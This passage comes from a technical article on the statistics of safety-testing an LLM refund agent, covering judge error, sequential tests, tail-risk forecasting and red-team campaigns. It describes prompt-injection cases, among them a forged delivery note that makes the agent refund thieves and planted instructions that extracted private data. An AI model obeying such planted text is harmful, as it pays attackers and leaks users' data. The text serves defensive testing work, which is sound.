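| 1,500 | 0.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With this judge, about a quarter of harmless pull requests would fail, and almost every nightly run would. A 60-trial gate keeps false blocks below 5% only if the judge wrongly flags no more than about one safe response in 1,170. This is another reason for the shop to read payment records with ordinary code.

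Showing that a judge is this good takes a lot of labelled data, because the formula for a clean run applies to judges too. If people check 200 safe responses and find no false flags, the judge's false-flag rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Lowering that upper bound to below 0.5% requires 598 safe responses with no false flags.

For rules based on a rate, the team can adjust the limit to allow for the judge. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit *L* on the true failure rate into a limit *L′* on the rate the judge reports:

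$$L' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,L.$$

TPR is the share of real failures the judge catches, and FPR is the share of safe responses it wrongly flags. For the judge in the earlier example, which catches 90% and wrongly flags 3%, a 2% limit on the true failure rate becomes a 4.7% limit on the reported rate. When failures are rare, a small error in the FPR can change the corrected rate considerably. If the FPR were 2% instead of 3%, a reported 4.7% would mean a true rate of about 3.1%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, from a small set of human labels and a much larger set of judge labels.

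Rerunning each flagged probe and blocking only if it is flagged again would cut the 60-trial gate's false blocks from 26% to 0.15%, if the judge's errors were independent from one run to the next. But a judge that misreads one polite refusal may well misread the next. Reruns also discard real failures, since a flaw that shows in 20% of trials would show twice in a row only 4% of the time.

In a zero-tolerance category, the team should confirm a failure by reading the conversation and payment record from the original trial, without requiring the agent to fail again, because a clean second run does not undo a refund the agent paid in the first.

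### Twenty categories at once

A nightly report usually divides the battery into categories, such as refunds, leaked data and abusive language. If the shop tests 20 categories separately at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%.$$

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each category is then tested at a 0.25% threshold, and the chance of any false alarm falls to 4.9%.

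Bhardwaj uses Holm's version of Bonferroni's rule, which is never less sensitive than the original. A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed. Holm's version compares the smallest of the 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. If the three smallest are 0.0010, 0.0026 and 0.0200, Bonferroni's rule flags only the first category, while Holm's also flags the second.

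Both corrections reduce power. At the 0.25% level, detecting a rise from 5% to 8% takes about 1,790 trials per version instead of 830. If the shop divides its probes equally, it has only 75 per category. An uncorrected test then has 80% power only if the rate rises from 5% to about 18%, and a corrected test only if it rises to about 25%. Category results are more useful as a guide to which conversations to read than as blocking rules.

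Reruns work better here than they do for single probes. If the shop reran each category that raised an alarm and blocked only when the second comparison was also significant, the chance of a false alarm in each category would be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, the same as under Bonferroni's rule, and the shop would need extra trials only on nights with an alarm. This holds only if the shop also reruns the baseline version, because otherwise a baseline that happened to come out low would distort both comparisons in the same direction.

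### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A fixed number of trials is wasteful when the first few are decisive. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, published in 1945, was developed for quality control in manufacturing and keeps a running score instead. The team chooses an acceptable failure rate $p_0$, an unacceptable one $p_1$, the probability α of failing an acceptable system, and the probability β of passing an unacceptable one. Each failed trial adds $\ln(p_1/p_0)$ to the score, and each passed trial adds $\ln((1-p_1)/(1-p_0))$, which is negative. The test ends with

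$$\text{fail if the score} \ge \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{pass if the score} \le \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

With an acceptable failure rate of 10%, an unacceptable rate of 20%, α = 5% and β = 10%, each failure adds 0.693 to the running total and each pass subtracts 0.118. The system fails once the total reaches 2.890, as it does after five failures in a row, and passes once the total falls to −2.251, as it does after twenty passes in a row.

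The test takes about 54 trials on average if the true rate is 10% or 20%, compared with about 102 for a fixed test with the same error rates. (Bhardwaj gives 52 and 34, but his formulas yield about 54 in both cases.) It takes longer if the true rate is between the two, averaging about 80 trials at 14.5%. The test has no maximum length, so a gate needs to cap the number of trials. The team also has to run the probes in random order, because a block of easy ones at the start could end the test too soon.

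Stopping early is safe only with a test designed for it. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value as results arrive will eventually find a "significant" one even when nothing is wrong. Developers do something similar when they rerun a failed gate until it passes. If a flaw shows up in 2% of trials, a 60-trial gate will miss it 30% of the time, and a developer who runs the gate up to three times will get a pass 65% of the time.

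Tests that stay valid whenever the tester stops are easiest to understand as betting. In Wald's example, the tester starts with one unit of money and bets that the system is worse than acceptable. Each failure doubles her money and each pass multiplies it by 8/9. If the true failure rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so on average she makes no profit. The chance that her money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, however often she checks.

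*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) applies the betting method to a paired comparison of two versions of a model. Each prompt scores +1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. A judge's predictions help determine which prompts people label next. Labelling stops once the evidence shows that the update is better, worse, or different by less than a set tolerance, and the chance of a wrong decision stays below the chosen level whenever it stops. The method needed fewer labels than the alternatives in simulations and on two sets of questions, which tested accuracy rather than resistance to attack.

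### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A test that stops at its cap may not have reached an answer. Bhardwaj proposes a third verdict for this case. He puts a 95% confidence interval around the observed rate, using Wilson's formula. For *x* failures in *n* trials, the two ends of the interval are

$$\frac{x + 1.92 \pm 1.96\sqrt{x(n-x)/n + 0.96}}{n + 3.84}.$$

The system passes if the whole interval for its failure rate lies within the limit and fails if the whole interval lies above it. Otherwise the verdict is *inconclusive*. Suppose the limit is 15% and 10% of trials fail. Five failures in 50 trials give an interval from 4.3% to 21.4%, and ten in 100 give one from 5.5% to 17.4%, so both results are inconclusive. Twenty failures in 200 give an interval from 6.6% to 14.9%, so the system narrowly passes.

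By this standard, a small gate cannot show that a system meets a strict limit. Even after 60 clean trials, the interval reaches 6.0%, which is inconclusive for a limit of 1%. (The earlier figure of 4.9% is lower because it comes from a one-sided bound.) Bhardwaj recommends a cap of 30 trials per scenario for typical pipelines and considers it adequate for detecting drops of 15 points. That is about right for testing one version against a fixed limit, since detecting a drop in the pass rate from 90% to 75% with 80% power takes about 33 trials. Detecting the same drop by comparing two versions takes about 77 trials of each.

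In Bhardwaj's scheme, a suite fails if any scenario fails. If none fails but at least one is inconclusive, the suite is inconclusive. A person then reviews it, and the program returns exit code 2, which a team can treat as a warning.

A 60-trial pull-request gate is inconclusive about almost every rate worth limiting, so sending every inconclusive result to a reviewer would be unworkable. The gate should block on confirmed failures of its stored probes and leave measuring rates to the nightly battery. If the nightly comparison is inconclusive, the job can automatically run more trials, up to a cap fixed in advance. If it is still inconclusive at the cap, the team should hold the release until someone signs a waiver, and the run should not become the new baseline. If inconclusive results counted as passes, a team could pass more easily by running fewer trials.

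### From a small test to many users

Failures that a nightly battery will probably miss can still be likely to occur in live use. Suppose a certain kind of hostile conversation makes the refund agent pay wrongly once in 10,000 times. The gate would detect this failure in 0.6% of its runs, and the nightly battery in 14%. Over 20,000 such conversations with customers, the chance of at least one wrong payment is 86%.

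Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that a single trial per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without using jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6% to 63.9%.

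Marking a request as harmful if the judge flags at least one of 10,000 answers makes the result very sensitive to the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 safe answers on average would mark 63% of requests as harmful even if every answer were safe. The judge was probably more accurate than that, because it marked only 17.9% of requests as harmful for Olmo-3-7B. If it errs equally often on every model, its mistakes can explain only a small part of the result for Llama.

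Ten thousand trials per probe are far too many for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then weighting each answer by how likely the original model would be to give it. This lets them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. But they create the unsafe version by altering the model's internal activations, which a team that rents its model from a provider usually can't do.

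Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst queries in a small test. For each query they estimate an *elicitation probability* $p_i$, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. If users send *n* queries once each, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i).$$

Much of this risk often comes from a few queries with a high $p_i$, and a small test probably contains none of the worst. Jones and colleagues found that the highest values rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score that one query in *n* would reach:

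$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}},$$

where *a* (a negative number) and *b* are the slope and intercept of the line. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The line through these two points predicts 4.6% for one query in 10,000 and 13% for one in 100,000. The worst attack among 100,000 would then succeed about once in eight tries, although nothing in the test had come close to that.

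The researchers tested such forecasts by using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. That is accurate enough to show a team that a clean test means little, but too rough to set a limit for a release. The main experiments calculated the probability of particular harmful texts directly, but a smaller one that used ordinary answers needed 100 to 500 of them per query. At 100 answers for each of its 1,500 probes, the shop would need 150,000 trials, as many as its battery runs in 100 nights, so it could do this only for a sample of probes before a major release.

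### Attackers who search

Jones and colleagues assume that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they leave out attackers who adjust to the model's answers. Every bound and sample size for a battery depends on a similar assumption. A 0.2% bound from 1,500 clean trials applies only to those probes unless the team drew them at random from a wider population. The shop's probes are mostly old attacks it has already fixed, so they don't represent any real population of attacks.

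Pre-release testers choose each attack based on the last one, so their success rate does not estimate any average. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues worked out what such a search can show, defining a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of all inputs and on which the system scores below a set standard. Finding one proves that the system is not robust. A search that finds none shows only that its strategy failed, unless that strategy would eventually find any failure mode that exists. Even then, the guarantee covers only groups of at least the minimum size, and an attacker can use much rarer inputs.

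The delivery-note attack was of this kind. If the battery had passed all 1,500 trials that week, the shop could have correctly reported its 0.2% bound, but the forged note would still have worked each time someone copied it.

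## Experiments on small and automated test runs

The calculations above predict how often a small test run will miss a fault. A team can also test this directly by deliberately adding faults to its application and checking whether the gate blocks the change. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, did this with a GPT-4.1 application that sorts support tickets into departments, using promptfoo as the gate.

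### A prompt without its safety rules

Maiorano prepared two damaged versions of the prompt. One lacked key safety constraints, and the other changed how the model chose departments. The original prompt and both damaged versions each handled 60 tickets from a customer-support dataset and 60 from an IT dataset. An automatic check looked for policy breaches, such as asking a customer for a password.

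| Tickets | Prompt | Handled within policy | Sent to the right department | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Original | 96.7% | 28.3% | Baseline |
| Customer support | Changed routing | 88.3% | 35.0% | Fail |
| Customer support | No safety constraints | 0% | 35.0% | Fail |
| IT | Original | 93.3% | 38.3% | Baseline |
| IT | Changed routing | 91.5% | 37.3% | Fail |
| IT | No safety constraints | 0% | 40.0% | Fail |

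Removing the constraints cut the policy pass rate by 0.97 on the customer-support tickets and by 0.93 on the IT tickets. Routing became slightly more accurate, so a gate that measured only accuracy would have let the dangerous prompt through.

But a gate doesn't need 60 tickets to catch a fault this large. The damaged prompt broke the policy every time and the original at most once in fifteen tickets, so a single ticket would almost certainly have been enough. The result shows that Maiorano had connected the gate properly, which is worth checking because some of the published scripts can't stop a build at all. It provides almost no evidence about whether the gate would catch a fault that appears in 5% of conversations.

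It is also strange that deleting rules would make a model break them on all 120 tickets. A model doesn't normally ask every customer for a password just because no rule forbids it. The edit may have done more than delete text, or the policy check may have relied on something in the deleted lines.

The milder fault is a harder test, and the gate's response to it is less reassuring than it looks. On the IT tickets, the changed prompt broke the policy just once more than the original. If two identical prompts each broke the policy on one ticket in fifteen, the second run would do worse than the first about four times in ten, so a gate that fails on a difference of one ticket would block many harmless changes. On the customer-support tickets, breaches rose from two to seven, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in twelve. The gate may have reacted to another measure, the share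 of tickets handled correctly from start to finish, but that share fell by only three percentage points on the IT tickets and rose on the customer-support tickets.

Maiorano does not report testing a harmless change as a control, so the experiment can't show whether this gate ever lets anything pass. It may not, because the written rule fails any run with policy violations, however good the other scores, and the original prompt had violations on both datasets.

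### An ordinary edit that did damage

The same paper contains a better example of a subtle fault, although Maiorano doesn't present it as one. In a separate comparison, a revised routing prompt replaced the department definitions with advice on when to escalate, policy reminders and a stricter output format. Maiorano ran both prompts on 200 tickets from each dataset, three times with different random seeds.

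Maiorano mainly discusses the revision's effect on speed and routing. The new prompt was faster on both datasets and slightly more accurate on the IT tickets. But policy violations rose by more than chance would plausibly explain, from 16 to 66 in 600 trials on the customer-support tickets and from 26 to 75 in 600 on the IT tickets.

This is much closer to a real pull request. Someone improved a prompt, even adding reminders of the policy, and the violation rate rose by eight percentage points. By the formulas for unpaired comparisons, a gate with 60 tickets per version would detect this rise only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 110 customer-support tickets, or 140 IT tickets, per version.

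### Behavioral fingerprints

A team can try to learn more from each run instead of adding more runs. A pass or fail verdict leaves out most of what happened in a run, such as the tools the agent called, the number of steps it took, the length of its answer, its errors and its cost. AgentAssay, the testing framework by Bhardwaj, turns the record of a run into a list of 14 numbers called a *behavioral fingerprint*.

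To compare two versions, AgentAssay averages each version's fingerprints and applies Hotelling's *T*² test, which extends the usual comparison of two averages to many measurements. The test scales the gap between the averages by the normal variation of each measurement and accounts for measurements that rise and fall together. One extra step therefore counts for more if an agent always takes three steps than if it takes anywhere between two and ten.

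Suppose a prompt change makes the refund agent stop looking up identity records. The pass rate may hardly change if most of the night's probes test something else, but the agent's fingerprint shifts because it makes fewer tool calls per conversation.

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models in three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and writing code. The first 5,250 trials checked that the software recorded runs correctly and measured how much behavior varied. Mistral-Large-3, for instance, wrote an average of 561 tokens (words or pieces of words) per run, while Llama-4-Maverick wrote 106. Another experiment used four of the models to compare five ways of checking for a regression.

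| Method | Trials per check | Cost per check | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of pass/fail trials | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Sequential pass/fail test | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
| The same, with the number of trials adjusted to the agent's variability | 20.3 | $0.058 | 86% |
| Full system, using stored runs | 0 | $0 | 94% |

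Elsewhere the report gives other rates for the same experiment, including 79% for fingerprints and 98% for the full system.

The agents passed every trial in this experiment, so the pass/fail tests had nothing to detect and their 0% alarm rate was the right result. The 86% rate is harder to interpret. Bhardwaj planted no faults and describes experiments with planted faults as still in preparation, so we can't tell whether those alarms were genuine detections or false alarms. The null test described earlier would have shown how often false alarms occur.

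The number of independent results is also smaller than it seems. Bhardwaj describes 25 independent repetitions for each of ten combinations of model and scenario. If the repetitions were independent, the fixed-size method alone would have needed 25,000 trials, more than three times as many as the whole study contains, so they must have reused many of the same runs.

Even if planted faults confirm the method, fingerprints are a poor rule for blocking pull requests, because they detect changes in behavior and most pull requests are meant to change behavior. A prompt edit that shortens answers, for example, would alter the fingerprint without harming anyone. Fingerprints could still help choose which conversations a reviewer should read, especially when the author of a change expected it to have no effect on the tools.

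The 78% saving from sequential testing is better supported, but it describes the easiest case. Every test stopped after 22 trials because the agents never failed. As in the earlier worked example of Wald's test, a team whose agent sometimes fails should expect to save about half the trials, and less if the failure rate is between the acceptable and unacceptable levels.

Bhardwaj, an independent researcher, created AgentAssay alone and also designed and ran these tests of it. Bhardwaj notes that the experiments leave out some cases, including agents under deliberate attack.

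### What a check costs

Bhardwaj estimates that one full regression check of an expensive agent could cost $25,000–75,000. This assumes 50 scenarios, a cost of $5–15 per run, and 100 trials of each scenario, which is about how many a fixed-size test needs to detect a ten-point drop.

The runs in the experiments cost far less than that. The most expensive model averaged a third of a cent per trial, because the agents did short tasks and wrote little. At the prices Bhardwaj lists, the first 5,250 trials would cost about $6, which is hard to reconcile with a total of $227 for all 7,605.

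So the price of a single run matters more than any saving from clever statistics. At a third of a cent each, the shop's 1,500 nightly probes would cost about $5 in total, so the shop would have no reason to economise on trials and could afford to run its most serious probes thirty times. At $5 each, the probes would cost $7,500 a night, and the shop would have to move most of them to a weekly schedule.

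AgentAssay's "100% savings" come from analysing recordings of earlier runs instead of running the agent. This is legitimate for some purposes. After the campaign's tester discovers the forged delivery note, the shop can search last month's conversations for refunds issued without an identity check, and the search needs no model calls. It can also apply a new judge to old answers to see which verdicts change.

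But a recording of the old version can't show what the new version would do. Bhardwaj accepts this in the theoretical part of the report, which lists regression detection among the tests that need live runs. Only the baseline results can come from stored runs. A check that never runs the new prompt therefore has no evidence about it, unless someone has already paid to run it elsewhere.

Long attacks are also hard to replay, because if the new version answers the attacker's first message differently, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer fits.

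Bhardwaj also gives a worked example in which the cost of a check falls from $750 to $11.10. Of its 50 scenarios, 35 use only recordings. Each of the other 15 gets about four trials on the real model and 14 on a cheaper model whose behavior correlates with it. By the formula for clean runs, the real model's failure rate could still be as high as 53% after passing all four trials. The cheaper model's trials are meant to reduce that uncertainty, but the correlation Bhardwaj uses is between fingerprints, such as patterns of tool use. Two models can call the same tools in the same order and still differ in which attacks they resist.

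### Choosing a representative subset

Running fewer, well-chosen probes also makes a check cheaper. Research on this began with tests of general ability. In 2024, tinyBenchmarks showed how to estimate a model's scores on popular leaderboards from a few per cent of the questions. In 2026, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues) and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues) applied the same family of methods to safety benchmarks.

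*Item response theory* comes from the design of examinations for people. It gives each model an ability θ, and each question *j* a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which describes how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The chance of a safe answer is

$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}.$$

The amount that one answer reveals about the model's ability is the question's *information*:

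$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,(1 - P_j(\theta)).$$

A question is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing it. For a question with a discrimination of 2, the information is 1 at even odds but only 0.08 if the model passes 98% of the time. Researchers estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination from many models' answers, then pick the most informative questions. They can use a *static* subset, which is the same for every model, or an *adaptive* test, in which each question depends on the model's answers so far.

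Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from up to 192 models to 5,255 questions in eight benchmarks. They used three-quarters of the models to choose questions, then tested how well those questions predicted the full scores of the remaining models. For refusal of harmful requests, 25 chosen questions had a typical error of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for 25 random ones. For a group of questions about harm in context, the errors were almost the same, at 6.5 points for chosen questions and 6.7 for random ones.

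Random selection quickly catches up with adaptive selection as the number of questions grows. Ten adaptively chosen questions clearly beat ten random ones on three of the eight benchmarks, with 18–34% less error. With 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight. On the combined score for all eight, 25 adaptive questions did as well as about 55 random ones.

Spagliardi and colleagues instead tested how well a subset of questions preserves the ranking of ten models that were not used to select the questions. On AIR-Bench 2024, the ranking from six adaptively chosen questions out of 5,694 had a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking, compared with 0.73 for six random questions. With 38 questions, the two methods performed nearly the same, at 0.94 and 0.93. On SafetyBench, random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with 556 questions, while the adaptive method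 was still below 0.90 with 3,000.

The two studies got different results on HarmBench, a set of direct requests for harmful help. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ten chosen questions worked better than ten random ones, while Spagliardi and colleagues found that random questions worked just as well as chosen ones. They used different models and measures of success, so both results could be correct.

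These methods work poorly for a gate of adversarial probes, mainly because they have a different goal. They select questions on which models differ and discard those that nearly every model passes, which would include regression cases. The shop's current agent and all recent versions pass the "colleague" probe every time, so the formula gives it almost no value, even though the probe is there to catch a future version that fails it.

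An error of 4.7 points is also too large for the shop, which wants to detect a rise of one point between two versions of the same agent. The same error is small for ranking models from different companies, whose scores may lie far apart.

Systems that are already quite safe need larger subsets, too. On a benchmark of hostile conversations written by people, where 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%, Spagliardi and colleagues needed 51 adaptively chosen questions to reach the correlation that took six on AIR-Bench. Careful selection did help here, since random selection needed more than 260 questions to match those 51.

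Both studies used fixed questions with one answer each. Spagliardi and colleagues leave agents to future work, and note that a model may reliably refuse direct requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that no single ability explained the scores on their eight benchmarks. In particular, models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. An agent that refused every request would score well on a subset made only of attacks, so the shop's gate should include some ordinary refund requests.

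*Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026), a paper on models that read images, lists three aims for a safety test. The test should separate good models from bad ones, contain items that can provoke obviously harmful answers, and cover varied situations. Separating models is the least important aim for a gate. The shop would do better to keep every zero-tolerance probe permanently and fill the remaining places with a random selection from each family of attacks. With 50 or more probes, a more elaborate selection method would probably help little.

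### Errors by the judge

Even a well-chosen test is useful only if its verdict is reliable. Verdicts can be unstable even in fuzzing, where a failure is usually a crash. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) analysed 23,907 bugs that Google's fuzzing service had found in 316 open-source projects. The service often found bugs quickly, and developers often fixed them quickly. But bugs that appeared in one run and not the next caused problems, as did runs that ran out of time or memory. Discoveries also came in bursts, so a period with few new bugs did not guarantee that none remained.

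Tests of language models add a judge that can misclassify an answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how often this happens for answers produced by attacks. The researchers used 100 HarmBench requests to attack four open models with five methods. An automatic judge scored all the answers, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful.

People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or about 22%. (The paper reverses the percentages, but its counts and description of the ratings support this reading.) Four other judges, including LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's own classifier, then classified a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, they did only slightly better than chance.

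The near-chance accuracy applies to answers that one judge had flagged, which are the ones a gate acts on. This selection had already removed most plain refusals, which a judge can recognise easily, so the result doesn't mean that judges are useless on every answer. People marked an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even partly or with incorrect information.

The type of attack also affected the errors. One method, Best-of-N, resends a request up to 10,000 times with small random spelling changes and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. With so many attempts, some harmless answers are bound to be misjudged as harmful and counted as successes. Any strategy that retries until the judge flags a breach has the same weakness, including the one that lowered the demonstration chatbot's pass rate in NVISO's test.

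*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. If that share is 22%, the 15% limit in promptfoo's example would shrink to about 3%. This corrects only for false alarms. The number of real breaches that the first judge missed is unknown, because people labelled none of the answers it had passed. The researchers also published a set of requests that judges assess more consistently. A gate built from such requests would lead to fewer disputes over results, but the team would need people to review the subjects it leaves out.

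A judge's errors are a particular problem when they depend on tone, because they can distort comparisons between versions. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that superficial features of an answer could sway safety judges, and that judges that agreed more often with humans were not necessarily harder to sway. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. If an engineer edits the refund agent's prompt to make it more apologetic, the measured failure rate may fall even though the agent grants the same requests. Checking the payment records avoids this problem for refunds, but no such record exists for an improper promise or an insult.

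Instructions in a judge's prompt may help less than a team would expect. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that safety judges mostly apply their own definition of safety even when the prompt gives a different one. The shop's rules are local, and no general definition of safety forbids a voucher for damaged goods without a photograph. A judge for that rule needs testing on labelled examples from the shop, including some where the correct verdict differs from the one a general-purpose judge would give.

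Using several judges, or several wordings of the same question, can reduce the errors. *Safer or Luckier?* found that a carefully chosen panel of models was more reliable, though style still affected its verdicts. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) averaged a model's safety scores over different wordings of the prompt. Three wordings gave about 60% of the improvement that came from fifteen, and seven gave about 83%. The study covered images and measured the quality of the model's probabilities, so the figures may not hold for verdicts on conversations. Three wordings require three times as many calls as one, but a team could limit the extra calls to probes that the first wording flags. That would remove some false alarms but would not catch any breaches that the first wording missed.

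### Repeated runs and silent changes

A verdict can change from one run to the next even when the team has changed nothing. Both the judge and the model under test contribute to this variation. *Safer or Luckier?* found that models acting as judges could give inconsistent judgments when they repeated the same task. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the temperature of the models under test to zero, which should remove most of the randomness, but the online services they used still did not return exactly the same answers each time.

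Maiorano's tables show roughly how large the effect is on a small run. In three runs, GPT-4.1-mini checked the same 60 scientific claims with the same number of retrieved passages. The runs apparently differed only in how Maiorano weighted the final score. The scores for how faithfully the answers followed the passages were 0.67, 0.59 and 0.59. The variation could come from the model, the automatic scorer or both.

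Changing the questions had a much larger effect. In another comparison, GPT-4.1 scored 0.67, 0.54 and 0.36 on three random sets of 60 claims. A team that drew a fresh random set for each pull request could see the score fall by 0.31 with no change to its application. This is another reason to replay stored probes.

Conventional software has this problem on a smaller scale. Bhardwaj cites research in which 2–16% of test failures in large projects came from tests that pass and fail without any change to the code. Developers usually treat such a test as broken and repair it. With a language model, the product's own output varies, so a customer may well receive the answer that failed.

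Some changes in results between runs are real, because the provider has altered the service without announcing it. The provider may send requests to different machines, compress the model to make it cheaper to run, or update the serving software. The nightly battery would detect the effect, but the team would first look for the cause in its own recent merges.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested two ways to recognise such a substitution. The simpler one is to give the service a short safety test and compare its estimated ability with an earlier estimate. They calculated that, for 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs among 134 models, 40 questions from at least one of the eight benchmarks could tell the two models apart. Because the useful benchmark differs from pair to pair, a team that doesn't know what has changed might need all eight tests, or 320 questions.

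The stricter method compares individual answers, because two models with the same overall ability can still fail on different questions. Among the 41 pairs that the short tests couldn't separate, the models typically disagreed on about 1,050 of the benchmarks' questions. The researchers collected new answers from 16 services on 500 selected questions and matched them with stored answers from known models. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models and correctly declined to separate two catalogue entries that seemed to be the same model under different names.

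These experiments compared different models. A provider's minor update would probably change far fewer answers, and the study doesn't establish how small a change the method can detect. A service's answers vary somewhat even without an update, so the team first has to measure this variation by running the same prompts several times while the service seems unchanged.

The shop could send such a fixed set of questions directly to the model every night, without the shop's own prompt, documents or tools. If the battery results get worse while these answers stay as stable as usual, one of the shop's own merges is the more likely cause. If both change on the same night, the engineer on duty should rerun yesterday's version of the agent before reverting anyone's work. If yesterday's version now fails too, the old baseline no longer describes the model that customers are using.

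## Studies of human and adaptive testing before release

Stored questions can show that a model has changed, but they can't reveal an attack that nobody has thought of. A team has to search for attacks like the forged delivery note to find them before a thief does. Teams usually pay people to do this before each release because people find attacks that automated batteries miss. That is true of batteries that replay old attacks, but much less certain of programs that revise an attack after every answer.

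### Planning the campaign

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team works, based on tests of more than 100 products by October 2024. The team starts a campaign with the harm a failure could do and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. For each attack, it records the system, the person the testers are imitating, their methods, the weakness and the harm. The testers may imitate an ordinary user instead of an attacker, since ordinary users can cause failures by accident. The team leaves out attacks that can't work, such as hiding instructions in an encoding that a small model can't read.

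At the shop, the worst harm is a refund to a thief. The security lead lists everything the agent reads before it pays a refund, including the customer's messages, the order record and the help pages, and the testers check who can write to each. While checking the order record, one of them notices that a stranger can edit the delivery note in it.

Pre-release testing should cover the whole application. In one Microsoft operation, the testers first got the system to reveal the names of internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made it write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. In another, the weakness was an outdated video-processing component, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

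The shop then freezes the release candidate, including its model, prompt, retrieval sources, tools and filters, so that findings from the first and second weeks apply to the same system. The provider could still change the model without notice, so the shop keeps sending its fixed questions every night. Adding a target late can also skew the results. The organisers of the month-long public contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) warn that adding OpenAI's o3 late may have inflated its failure rate. By then, participants had probably learned which attacks worked.

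Testers can have as much information as an insider or as little as a customer. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) advise companies to tell testers about every defence, because security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows the design. The shop gives its six testers the system prompt, the list of tools, test accounts and the test copy of the payment system.

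*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which participants saw the whole conversation around their planted text and knew exactly which action to trigger. Results obtained with this much access describe a bad case rather than a typical one, and the paper treats its success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

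Specialists are most useful where a layperson can't tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one. Bullwinkel and colleagues find language models adequate for judging simple matters such as hate speech, but have relied on experts for content that neither the team nor a model could assess. They also recommend recruiting people from different cultures. Because some of the material is disturbing, they advise letting testers stop when they need to and supporting their mental health.

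A developer can combine several kinds of outside test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model by the developer Reflection, lists an automated attacker called Shade and a public contest, both from the security company Gray Swan. The contest ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection also entered the model in a three-week bug bounty that paid outsiders for finding faults in agents set up as they are in real products.

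A campaign may end with many weaknesses still unfound. Dziemian's contest lasted three weeks, and successes rose almost in a straight line with the number of attempts, with no sign of slowing. Part of that rise may be repetition, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded attack counted as new. The shop should therefore count distinct weaknesses rather than successful attacks. If its testers are still finding new weaknesses on the last day, the two-week campaign was too short.

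### From a finding to a regression case

The team should agree on how to grade findings before testing starts, or two reviewers may disagree about the same conversation. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale, a company that tests models for their developers, grades conversations. Graders first score what the user asked for, without reading the answer, since a harmless answer can make the request look innocent. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply.

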